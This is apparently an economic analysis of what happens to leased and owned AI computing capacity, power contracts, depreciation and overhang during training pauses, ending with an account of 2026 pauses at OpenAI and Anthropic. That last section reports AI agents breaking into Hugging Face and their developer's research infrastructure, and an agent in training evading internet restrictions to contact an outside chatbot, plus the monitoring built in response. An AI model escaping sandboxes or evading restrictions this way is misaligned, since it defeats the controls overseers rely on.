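| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Maximum total | About $44 billion to $46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |
| Earliest date to give notice | After the first three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
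| Notice period | 90 days, for either side | 90 days, for either side |

The 90-day exit is unusual for a deal of this size, and Elon Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term. It lets SpaceX take the chips back if xAI needs them. Anthropic can also leave if it finds cheaper computing capacity, which Quiroz-Gutierrez describes as a risk to SpaceX's income. A cloud company relying on loans secured on five-year contracts would have found it much harder to offer such terms.

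SpaceX played down that risk when the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked why it had not filed the contracts. It replied that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed" to other customers or to SpaceX's own models. SpaceX wrote this on 1 June, during a shortage, and it had an interest in showing that it didn't depend on Anthropic.

By the third quarter, Customer B provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5.0 billion. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* gives the AI division's revenue as $7.56 billion, so Customer B probably accounted for about two thirds of it.

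SpaceX was reportedly offering roughly 50,000 H200s at a discount in November. They may come from Colossus 1, where Epoch AI counts the same number. If so, Anthropic is already giving up part of the cluster, and SpaceX has found that part somewhat harder to redeploy than it told the regulator.

SpaceX also rents computing to Google, which will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with processors and memory, according to a June SpaceX filing reported by The Next Web. That is about $11.46 per GPU-hour, more than twice Anthropic's original rate, perhaps because Google is getting newer chips. Google described the rented computing as bridge capacity to meet demand for its Gemini Enterprise product. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) lists Google, Anthropic and the startup Reflection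 AI as customers in October.

### What the same contract would do in a pause

A halt to training wouldn't directly free the chips at Colossus 1 in Memphis, because Anthropic leases them from SpaceX to serve Claude subscribers. But Anthropic could serve those subscribers with chips previously used for training elsewhere and then give SpaceX notice that it is ending the lease. The spare capacity would then be at Colossus 1 instead of the sites where training stopped.

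SpaceX would be an obvious supplier for Anthropic to drop. It probably supplied most of the expensive short-term computing on which Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, because its third-quarter income from Customer B almost exactly matches that amount.

The 90-day notice period is too long for Anthropic to save money by giving notice in a short pause. At $3.1 billion a month, it would pay about $102 million a day, or $4.3 billion over six weeks. Even if it could give notice on the first day, it would have to pay for 90 days, or $9.2 billion. It would save nothing during the pause and would lose the chips about seven weeks after training resumed. In a 180-day pause, it could save about $9.2 billion by giving notice on the first day, because payments would stop halfway through.

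A six-week pause would therefore leave these chips with Anthropic, which would have strong reasons to use them. After about three months, they could return to SpaceX, which would need another customer. In a coordinated pause, xAI would presumably have stopped training too, so SpaceX couldn't use them to train the next version of Grok. It could offer them to Google or the Pentagon, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reports was in talks about renting capacity, but other cloud companies might be looking for customers at the same time.

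### Selling the chips

An owner could also sell its chips, but selling is slower than renting them out and harder to reverse. Most sales of used accelerators are private, so there are few reliable figures for volumes and prices. A new H100 costs $25,000 to $35,000, which is a rough upper limit for the price of a used one.

Suppose a used H100 sells for $20,000, and the dealer's margin, transport and testing take 15%, or $3,000. Renting out the same chip for six weeks at October's rate of $2.74 an hour would bring in about $2,760 before electricity costs. Selling would therefore cost the owner more than six weeks' rent, and the owner would have to buy another chip when the pause ended.

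Even in a year-long pause, renting would be better at that price, because the chip would earn about $24,000 and the owner would still have it at the end. Selling makes more sense for an owner that needs cash at once or expects rents to collapse. If a long pause drove rents down to $1 an hour, the chip would earn only $8,760 in a year, but buyers would know this and offer less.

Moving servers to a new owner is slow. Colossus 1 has about 200,000 H100s and H200s, which would fill 25,000 servers at the usual eight per server. A crew that removed 200 servers a day would need about four months to take them all out. Before removal, the owner has to wipe its data and get the lender to give up its claim. Afterwards, the buyer has to transport, install and test the servers. A buyer abroad may also need an export licence.

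The buyer also needs a building with enough power and cooling. Burch reported in August 2025 that companies had already leased 75% to 85% of the new data-centre capacity due through 2029. Used chips would be most useful to a buyer that already had space or could replace older, less efficient chips.

The simplest way around these problems is to sell the whole site with the chips in place, or to sell the company that owns it. Negotiating the sale could take months, but the chips could keep running in the meantime. When the pause ended, though, the developer's former cluster might belong to a competitor, or to a company that had never joined the pause.

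### Paying for power nobody uses

A large site usually pays an energy charge for each kilowatt-hour it uses and a demand charge for the wires, transformers and sometimes power stations needed to meet its highest demand. Utilities have begun setting minimum demand charges for data centres so that other customers don't have to pay for equipment built for a site that later uses less power.

Ohio's utility regulator approved one such tariff for AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A 300-megawatt site would pay for at least 255 megawatts. The minimum payment is for use of the network, since customers in Ohio can buy the electricity itself from competing suppliers.

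The actual rates have several parts and change over time. A rough estimate of the bill can use a demand charge of $10 per kilowatt a month and an energy price that brings the total to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour at full power. Chips that are switched on but idle draw 20% to 25% of full power.

| 300-megawatt site | Demand charge per month | Energy per month | Total per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
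| At full power | $3.0 million | $18.9 million | $21.9 million |
| Chips on but idle | $2.55 million | $3.8 million to $4.7 million | $6.3 million to $7.3 million |
| Everything off | $2.55 million | $0 | $2.55 million |

Switching everything off would save 88% of the electricity bill. The owner would owe the other 12% either way, which gives them slightly more reason to keep the chips running. The minimum charge would be higher where the utility also supplies the power. For example, Dominion Energy's new tariff in Virginia sets a 60% minimum for generation as well as an 85% minimum for the network. With a demand charge of $25 per kilowatt, the 85% minimum alone would cost $6.4 million a month.

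Even that is small compared with the rent for the chips. Colossus 1 is in Tennessee and isn't subject to Ohio's tariff, but its share of Anthropic's original monthly fee, by number of GPUs, was about $850 million, more than 300 times the minimum power bill in the first example. A developer would hardly base its decision to use the chips on the power contract.

Some data-centre companies also sign long-term agreements to buy power from a generator at a fixed price. Microsoft, for example, signed a 20-year agreement with Constellation for the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island. If a site stops using its power, the company can often resell it on the wholesale market. A site that leaves 300 megawatts unused for six weeks would have about 302,000 megawatt-hours to sell. If the company paid $60 per megawatt-hour and resold the power at $40, it would lose about $6 million. If it resold at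 $80, it would gain the same amount.

Reselling power can earn more than using it. In August 2023, during a heatwave in Texas, the bitcoin miner Riot Platforms reported $31.7 million in credits for cutting its demand, more than three times the value of the bitcoin it mined that month. AI chips earn far more per megawatt than bitcoin machines, so a developer would rarely switch off busy chips for such credits, though it could be worthwhile if the chips had no other work. Customers of ordinary utilities usually can't resell power and can only use less.

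A grid connection is harder to pass on. It serves a particular site, so a company that moves its chips to another state has to leave it behind. A buyer or new tenant can often take it over with the building, but the utility may want to approve the change and check that the new customer can pay. The rules for connecting large electricity users may also change. IBTimes UK reports that in June 2026 US federal energy regulators ordered all six regional grid operators under their jurisdiction to justify or reform those rules.

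Renting out the chips in place avoids most of these problems. The site keeps its grid connection and power supplier, so the new user can start without waiting for a utility to build anything.

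## How the length of a pause affects depreciation, new orders and stockpiled capacity

A company may be able to rent out a cluster within weeks, but most of its other computing decisions span years. Owners spread the cost of a chip over five or six years, and chipmakers order parts two years ahead. A six-week pause hardly affects either, but a three-year pause would last for half the time many owners expect to use a chip. The length of a pause also affects how much new hardware builds up before developers can train again.

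### Depreciation continues while chips are idle

A company that buys a chip usually spreads the price evenly over the chip's useful life, the number of years it expects to use the chip, and records each year's share as an expense called depreciation. At the $50,000 assumed earlier, an H100 and the equipment around it would add $8,333 a year to the owner's expenses over six years, or $12,500 a year over four.

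Switching the chip off makes no difference to this, because US accounting rules require a company to keep depreciating equipment that it idles temporarily.

| Idle period | Share of a six-year life | Share of a four-year life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six weeks | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| One year | 17% | 25% |
| Three years | 50% | 75% |

For a cluster of 100,000 such chips, worth $5 billion, depreciation over six idle weeks comes to $96 million with a six-year life and $144 million with a four-year one. The owner would record the same expense if every chip were busy, so the loss from idling is the income the chips would have earned. At October's rent of $2.74 per chip per hour, less about 15 cents for electricity, that would be $261 million.

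A long pause could also force the owner to record an impairment, a one-off write-down made when the owner no longer expects equipment to earn back the amount still on the books. After two years of a six-year life, the H100 in the example would still be on the books at $33,333, with about 35,000 hours left to rent. The owner can recover that amount if rents average at least $1.10 an hour. At $2.74, even a whole idle year would not cause an impairment. If rents fell to $1 an hour for the rest of the chip's life, the owner would have to record one even if the chip never stood idle.

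OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so cloud companies would record most of this depreciation. The developers would record the fees they still owe.

### How long a chip stays useful

In the early 2020s, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft extended the useful life of their servers from three or four years to six, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research. The change raised their reported profits. It cut Alphabet's depreciation by $3.9 billion in 2023, TechRadar reports.

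The companies' estimates have since diverged. From January 2025, Amazon cut the useful life it assumes for some servers from six years to five. It attributed the change to faster technology development, particularly in AI, in a filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Amazon also retired some equipment early, which cost about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024, according to the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet. Shaping Tomorrow's *AI’s Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026) reports that Meta has raised its estimate from four years to five and a half. Meta uses seven years for some servers that don't run AI, according to CTech.

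Michael Burry, the investor who criticised these accounts, thinks two to three years would be more realistic. He estimated that using these shorter lives would reduce the big cloud companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion over several years, the National Law Review reports. Nvidia replied that its customers use four to six years because they have seen chips last and stay in use that long. An analysis in SiliconANGLE also rejects two to three years, because chips that train models today can run them later, but predicts that companies will settle on five years instead of six.

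This disagreement comes partly from different definitions of when a chip is used up. In Fortune (2026), a critic named Brightman argues that a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. By the earlier figures, an H100 stops repaying its cost when its rent falls below about $1.30 an hour, but is worth running until the rent falls to about 30 cents. A pause that pushed rents down to 80 cents would make the chip obsolete by Brightman's definition, but its owner would keep renting it out.

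### What an idle hour costs

A chip's early years are usually worth more than its later ones because better chips keep arriving, but straight-line depreciation spreads the chip's cost evenly across them. Epoch AI estimates that the work a chip does per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year. If rental prices fall to match, an hour on an existing chip loses about 23% of its value each year (1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.77).

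With that decline, a new chip that works for six years earns about 29% of its lifetime income in the first year and 69% in the first three. Six idle weeks at the start would cost nearly 4% of that income, about twice the 1.9% in the accounts. A pause is therefore most expensive for developers with the newest chips, which they are also most likely to use for large training runs.

Leaving the chips idle wouldn't recover much of this loss. Even if a chip suffered no wear during an idle year and then worked for a full six years, its total output would be worth 23% less than if it had started on time.

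Rents didn't follow this pattern in 2026. Because of the shortage, an H100 cost about 50% more to rent in August than in January, so an owner who waited until August to rent one out would have earned more per hour. But the owner would have lost seven months' rent, and a coordinated pause would ease the shortage that made rents rise.

A pause of several years could slow the depreciation of existing chips if chipmakers had less reason to develop better ones. Old chips would then face less competition from new ones, and a six-year life might turn out to be realistic. But the pause would also reduce demand for old chips, so they could last longer while earning less.

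### Which orders are already fixed

Developers have committed to renting computing capacity, cloud companies have ordered chips to provide it, and chipmakers have ordered memory, packaging and factory capacity to make the chips. A pause reduces the amount of new hardware only if at least one of these companies can cancel its commitments and chooses to.

Anthropic must pay about $414 billion of its commitments whether or not it uses the computing. OpenAI expects to spend $750 billion on computing by 2030, 艾 reports, but a spending plan is easier to change than a signed contract. Nvidia (2026) told investors that Amazon's cloud division is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and mid-2028. Customers have signed contracts for more than $2 trillion of future cloud services, so cloud companies have good reason to keep building.

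Nvidia's purchase commitments rose from $95.2 billion in January 2026 (Nvidia, *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*) to $390 billion in October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) gives the schedule.

| Period | Nvidia's purchase commitments |
| --- | --- |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | $69 billion |
| February 2027 to January 2028 | $203 billion |
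| February 2028 to January 2029 | $92 billion |
| Later | $26 billion |

About 70% of the total falls due by the end of January 2028. A one-year pause beginning in December 2026 would end before then, so most of the parts for that year's chips were already on order.

In its filing for the quarter to July, Nvidia (2026) says that it can sometimes cancel, reschedule or adjust these agreements before it places firm orders, possibly at extra cost. It also warns that it may be unable to reduce its commitments if demand is lower than expected. The filing doesn't show how much of the total Nvidia can cancel.

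If Nvidia couldn't cancel, it would have a strong reason to make the chips anyway and sell them for less. Its gross margin is about 75%, so a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make, and Nvidia could halve the price and still cover that cost. A pause that reduced demand could therefore make chips much cheaper before it made them scarcer.

Nvidia couldn't always find another buyer when it lost one. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence to sell the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for parts it had promised to buy. It later received licences for some sales, but the Chinese government restricted them. A government rule can quickly turn purchase commitments into losses, as it did here, but the H20 was a weakened chip that customers elsewhere had little reason to want, whereas a pause in training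 would leave Nvidia with its best chips to sell.

Nvidia also has agreements worth $32 billion to rent capacity from smaller cloud companies if they can't rent it to anyone else. Nvidia therefore bears part of the risk if demand falls, so these companies can keep ordering chips during a pause with less fear of being unable to rent them out.

Plans for new buildings are easier to change. Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio. The campus has nine phases, and each guarantee begins only when the lease for its phase begins. The first phase should be ready between February 2028 and January 2029. A six-week pause would hardly affect such a project, but a pause expected to last until 2030 would give everyone involved a reason to delay the later phases.

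### How much less gets built in the long run

In the earlier example, the number of chips was fixed and rents fell until other users took the spare ones. If a pause lasts long enough, lower rents also lead companies to build less. How much less depends on the elasticity of supply, *e*ₛ, the percentage by which suppliers reduce the amount of computing when its price falls by 1%. The elasticity of demand, *e* in the earlier example, is now *e*_d.

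Suppose the developers permanently withdraw a small share *w* of the world's demand for computing, and the price falls by *p* percent. Other users take up *e*_d × *p*, and suppliers provide *e*ₛ × *p* less. Together these have to close the gap:

*w* = *e*_d × *p* + *e*ₛ × *p*

so *p* = *w* ÷ (*e*_d + *e*ₛ), and

share of the withdrawal that other users absorb = *e*_d ÷ (*e*_d + *e*ₛ)

share by which total use falls = *e*ₛ ÷ (*e*_d + *e*ₛ)

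For example, suppose the developers withdraw 3% of demand, with *e*_d = 1 and *e*ₛ = 2. A 1% price cut is enough to rebalance supply and demand. Other users take up 1% and suppliers provide 2% less, so total use falls by two thirds of the amount withdrawn. The reduction comes from chips that were never built or never replaced when they wore out, so no chips are idle at that point.

| Elasticity of supply | Absorbed by other users if *e*_d = 1 | Absorbed by other users if *e*_d = 0.5 |
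| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 5 | 17% | 9% |

When *e*ₛ is zero, other users absorb everything, as in the earlier example, provided that rents still cover the avoidable cost.

The formula works best for small changes. It also measures both responses as shares of the whole market, which matters if the withdrawing developers are large. If the other users make up only three quarters of the market, an elasticity of 1 among them counts as 0.75 in the formula. With *e*ₛ = 2, they would then absorb 27% of the withdrawal instead of 33%.

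The formula also describes a lasting withdrawal, and companies respond less to a temporary one. Suppose a chip takes six months to arrive and then works for five years, and the value of an hour of its work falls 23% each year. If a company orders the chip at the start of a one-year pause, it can't use the chip for training for the first six months after delivery, which account for about 17% of the chip's lifetime value. In a three-year pause, it can't do so for two and a half years, which account for about two thirds of the lifetime value. Even then, the company might order the chip for inference.

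### How strongly supply responds

Indirect evidence suggests that *e*ₛ changes a great deal over time. It is probably close to zero for the first year, because most of the chips due in that period are already on order and existing factories can keep producing them profitably at much lower prices.

The shortage makes the first year's response even smaller. Nvidia called its sales forecast for the year from February 2027 "a supply-constrained outlook", according to StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, and in November it repeated that demand exceeded supply. It has also been honouring prices it agreed earlier, although its own costs have risen. While customers are still waiting to buy at those prices, a cancelled order wouldn't make chips cheaper, so the formula would apply only once no customers were waiting.

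Supply responds much more over several years. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) describes Nvidia's agreement with the chip packager Amkor, worth nearly $3 billion, and plans for Kinsus to expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present size. Nvidia may also pay suppliers in advance so that they can expand sooner. Companies make such plans when they expect growth, and they would presumably cancel many of them if they expected a long pause.

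Land, power and buildings take longer. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, said in August that they were "often two to three years out", as SiliconANGLE reports. A company can stop planning a new site immediately, but that won't reduce the world's computing capacity until the site would have opened.

Companies can also cancel a planned factory more easily than they can close an existing one. Once a company has paid for a factory, it will keep running it as long as sales cover the running costs, just as the owner of a chip keeps renting it out. When demand weakens, supply should therefore fall slowly, mostly because companies decide not to start new plants and data centres.

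A reasonable guess is that *e*ₛ is close to zero in the first year and above 1 after three or four. If *e*_d is between 0.5 and 1, other users would absorb nearly all of the withdrawn demand at first, but half of it or less in the long run.

### Compute overhang

People who worry about a compute overhang think that once a pause ends, developers would use the accumulated computing capacity to make up the lost progress very quickly. They fear that a sudden jump would leave less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour than gradual progress would.

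The term "overhang" also has an older meaning. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a world with enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems as soon as somebody writes the software. In debates about pausing, the term usually means how much leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems if allowed to, especially by using more computing for training. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it in roughly this way.

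The size of the overhang depends on how long the pause lasts and how much computing capacity companies keep adding. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown four- or fivefold a year, and that OpenAI's total grew about fourfold. If a developer's total kept growing fourfold a year during a pause, it could use 64 times as much computing after three years as at the start.

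Investment would probably slow, but even flat spending would add a lot of computing capacity. The world's operating capacity tripled in 2025 to about 16 million H100e, so about 10.7 million were added that year. If companies kept spending the same amount, and better chips let that money buy 30% more computing each year, they would add about 14 million H100e in the first year, 18 million in the second and 23 million in the third. The world would then have about 4.5 times as much computing capacity as at the end of 2025, ignoring chips that wear out.

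| Length of pause | Growth if computing quadruples every year | Growth if spending stays flat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six weeks | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| One year | 4 times | 1.9 times |
| Three years | 64 times | 4.5 times |

These figures show how closely the overhang depends on investment. If a long pause leads companies to build much less, they will also have much less computing capacity when training resumes. People who expect both a collapse in chip orders and an enormous overhang need to explain where the extra chips would come from. If demand from other users keeps companies building, the pause does little damage to the industry but leaves a larger overhang.

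A common objection is that progress needs more than computing. Researchers learn from each generation of models how to build the next, so a developer that skipped several generations to start a run 64 times larger would probably meet problems with data, software and unstable training that smaller runs would have revealed. If the pause allowed small experiments, developers might still prepare for these problems, because much of the research could continue at that scale. For AI Impacts, one of the main cruxes is whether a laboratory would return to its old rate of progress after a pause or catch up with where it would have been without one.

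AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies and didn't find them, which gives the sceptics some support. A reader replied that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This plausible objection weakens the historical comparison, but it doesn't show that AI would catch up.

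Money could also limit the jump. Epoch AI notes that the second phase of xAI's Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and that a thousandfold increase in computing would cost at least a thousand times as much. Nobody knows whether a model trained at that scale would earn the money back, so companies have good reason to scale up in steps. This objection is weaker for chips that a developer already has, because the developer would give up only the other work those chips could do for a few months.

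Even a large overhang doesn't by itself show that a pause is a bad idea. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that an overhang makes a pause harmful from the claim that it only makes a pause less helpful. Suppose a developer pauses for a year and then needs three months to catch up completely. For those fifteen months, its models are less capable than they would have been without the pause. The pause provides extra time, but the developer makes fifteen months of progress in the last three. Whether this is worse than no pause depends on how much useful safety work people do in the first year and how dangerous the three months of rapid progress are.

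Some people argue for advancing AI as fast as possible so that spare hardware never builds up. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this "suicidal" because researchers are too far from knowing how to make the resulting systems safe. Gradual progress is useful only if people can learn to control the systems before they become too dangerous.

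### When the capacity has been leased out

Whether the developer can use all of its chips again on the day the pause ends depends on what it did with them during the pause. The overhang argument often assumes that it can.

| Use during the pause | How soon the developer could train on the chips | What it would give up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left idle | Hours or days | Nothing |
| Serving its own customers | Hours or days | Income from those customers |
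| Leased out with 90 days' notice | About three months | The rent |
| Leased out for five years at the start of a one-year pause | Four years, unless the tenant agrees to leave | The rent, or whatever the tenant wants for leaving |

Chips in the first two rows are about equally easy to switch back to training. But a company that has spent a year signing up customers will find it expensive to disappoint them, so it may switch the chips back gradually. Long leases make a bigger difference. When the five-year lease in the table ended, an hour on those chips would be worth only about 27% of its original value.

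A developer that had leased out its chips could still rent others, but all the paused developers would probably want to do this at once. In the earlier example, with a demand elasticity of 0.5, a pause that freed 4 million H100e lowered rents to 56% of their old level. To get the same number of chips back from other users, developers would have to bid rents up by about 78%. They could afford that if the new models were valuable enough, but gathering chips into clusters large enough for training would take longer than switching on an idle cluster.

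Long leases are attractive to someone who worries about an overhang because they keep the chips useful during the pause and slow the restart. Holding the chips idle in reserve wastes them and leaves the developer ready to train immediately. The drawback of leasing is that the tenant might train a frontier model on the leased chips.

### Weeks, a year and several years

In a pause of about six weeks, developers would probably keep most of the freed capacity, because finding outside tenants would take too much of that time. They would use what they could for experiments and customers and leave the rest idle. The loss would be a few percent of the chips' lifetime value. Orders would hardly change, and developers would restart with perhaps 10% to 20% more computing capacity than before.

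A year is long enough for much of the capacity to move to other users. Developers could drop short-term rentals and sublet clusters, and lower rents would have time to attract new work. Companies might start ordering less during the year, but most of the hardware they didn't order would have arrived after the pause ended. Because supply would be nearly fixed and the wait fairly short, the overhang is a serious concern for a one-year pause.

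In a pause of several years, the largest effect would probably be on capacity that companies never build. If *e*ₛ reached 2, this unbuilt capacity would account for between two thirds and four fifths of the withdrawn demand. Many of the chips freed by the pause would be near the end of their useful lives by the time training resumed, so it would hardly matter whether they had sat idle for the first six weeks.

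Companies act on how long they expect a pause to last, and they may be wrong. Nine six-week pauses in a row would last just over a year. If each extension came as a surprise, developers might keep their clusters ready the whole time without trying to rent them out, and they would have little reason to cut their orders. A single pause announced from the start as a year long would probably leave far fewer chips idle.

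## What the pauses of 2026 did to computing use

Two frontier developers independently held back training in 2026. OpenAI did so twice, both times after AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) got around their restrictions. Anthropic did so once, as a precaution. The companies did not coordinate in August. Four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't need one if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

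| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What the company said about the freed capacity | Rented to others? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August; some inference in research clusters | Smaller training runs, safety tests and work on other models | After 7 August, other models took up most of it; no figures for late July | Not disclosed |
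| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and inference with tools for the most capable models | Security tests using AI agents; other work not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### OpenAI in July: a sharp fall

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are closed-off software environments in which a model can run code. OpenAI soon restored the service with heavy restrictions, but computing use for reinforcement learning fell sharply while its teams rebuilt their work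 to fit the restrictions (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026).

The two-week pause came during this period, although OpenAI announced it only on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also stopped some inference, barring frontier models in its research clusters from any work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. OpenAI then checked these jobs one by one and let some resume, while others needed further changes.

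OpenAI didn't say how it used the chips in the meantime. They may have stayed in use, since pretraining, customer traffic and inference without tools could all have continued. But many reinforcement learning jobs depended on the same service, so they stopped together, and any work that replaced them had to be of a different kind. If a pause left large numbers of chips idle at any point in 2026, it was most likely in the last third of July.

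### OpenAI in August: most of the capacity moved

There are much better figures for what happened next. On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, the model it was preparing for release, might be capable of serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI therefore required Astra to run in more secure research environments, but many of Astra's jobs weren't ready for them.

In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number allocated to other model classes rose by 17.2%. According to OpenAI, the increase offset about 85% of the fall. These figures cover only the reinforcement learning jobs OpenAI analysed, but they are the most direct public evidence of what a frontier developer does with chips it can't use as planned.

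OpenAI gave only percentages, but they are enough to work out the relative sizes of the two GPU allocations. If Astra-class models had 100 units of GPUs before the restrictions, they lost 59.2, and other models gained 85% of that, or about 50.3. That was a 17.2% increase, so the other models must have started with about 293 units.

| Class of model | Allocation before | Allocation in the following week |
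| --- | --- | --- |
| Astra | 100 | 41 |
| Others | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

Total allocation fell by only about 2%. If the other models' allocation would have stayed at 293 without the pauses, other work absorbed at least 85% of the capacity the pauses freed, and more if some of the remaining chips went to work outside the analysis, such as serving customers.

However, the other models might not have stayed at 293 even without the new restrictions on Astra. Their teams had also lost time in July, and some were probably still getting their jobs running again in August, so part of the 17.2% rise may have been recovery. OpenAI calls the pattern only "consistent with" substitution, and adds that staff reported finding other uses for chips they could no longer use for restricted work.

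OpenAI had plenty of other uses for the computing capacity. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of inference a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI concludes that "compute remains valuable and flexible" when new controls arrive, and that it will move to other uses within the research organisation.

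This supports the view that a developer can quickly find its own uses for freed chips, but the chips went mostly to training other models. Those models could use the same chips, and their teams already had experiments to run. A coordinated pause on all reinforcement learning above a low threshold would have stopped much of this work too.

The freed chips were also easier to reuse because Astra-class models had only about a quarter of the allocation. The other models could take up most of those chips by growing 17%. If the restrictions had instead cut the other models' allocation by 59.2%, Astra-class work would have had to grow to about two and a half times its size within a week to make up for 85% of the loss. OpenAI might have managed this, but its August figures don't show that it could.

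These figures measure how chips were allocated, but not how busy the chips were after moving to other models, or whether researchers considered the extra experiments nearly as useful as the work they replaced. OpenAI described the new security requirements as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research", so moving the chips didn't fully make up for the disruption.

### Safeguards also use chips

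Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the GPUs allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning ran tests of safety and security improvements. Outsiders might have seen a busy cluster and assumed that ordinary training was continuing.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the monitored inference, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. The monitoring covers inference during reinforcement learning as well as evaluations.

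For every 100,000 GPUs running monitored inference, OpenAI would need another 20,000 to monitor them. If it had only 100,000 in total, about 83,000 could run inference and the other 17,000 would monitor them. All 100,000 would be in use, but they would do a sixth less inference. The monitoring continues after the pause, unlike the experiments that replaced Astra's training.

### The largest run

The longest part of OpenAI's first pause affected its largest planned reinforcement learning run, intended for future versions of Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. That was 39 days after OpenAI shut down the container service. The company didn't say when the run would have started without the pause or how many chips it needed.

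OpenAI's training run for Astra, its largest until then, used more than 100,000 GPUs at one site of Stargate, the company's data-centre programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). As a rough estimate, if the postponed run also needed 100,000 GPUs for the whole 39 days, the hold freed about 94 million GPU-hours. That capacity would be worth about $490 million at the $5.27 per GPU-hour that Anthropic originally paid SpaceX.

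OpenAI wouldn't have lost all of that money, since it could use the chips for other work. The hold partly overlapped with the week covered by the company's published allocations, so the 85% may already include some of the same chips.

### The September pause was broader

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested its defences further, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports.

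OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference with its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Most of the affected work may have stopped for less than 11 days, because OpenAI stopped the first run before it decided on the wider pause.

This pause removed some of the easiest alternatives. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using the equivalent of 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day an employee worked. Coding agents use tools, so a broad ban on tool use would have stopped this work wherever it relied on the most capable models. Researchers could presumably still use older models.

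Serving customers was probably a better use for the chips. OpenAI had released Astra on 3 September, and its reference to resuming "internal" inference suggests that public access had continued. If use of Astra was growing, the company could have moved some of the research chips to serve it. But it published no figures like those for August, so nobody outside the company can tell how much capacity it moved and how much stood idle.

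At least some chips were used for security work. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in its software. But even a large team of agents would probably need far fewer chips than a frontier training run.

OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model whose agent had reached the chatbot. That wasted the computing already used to train it, which isn't part of the freed capacity. If the run had used 20,000 GPUs for ten days, for example, OpenAI would have lost 4.8 million GPU-hours, even if it found another use for every chip right away.

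### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's pause is longer but narrower. The company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

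The company did not say how much computing this freed. At its third-quarter rate of spending, six weeks of training, research and internal use would cost about $3 billion, assuming those uses still made up two thirds of its computing bill. Pretraining is only part of that $3 billion, and if the postponed run would have needed a tenth of it, the delay freed computing worth about $300 million.

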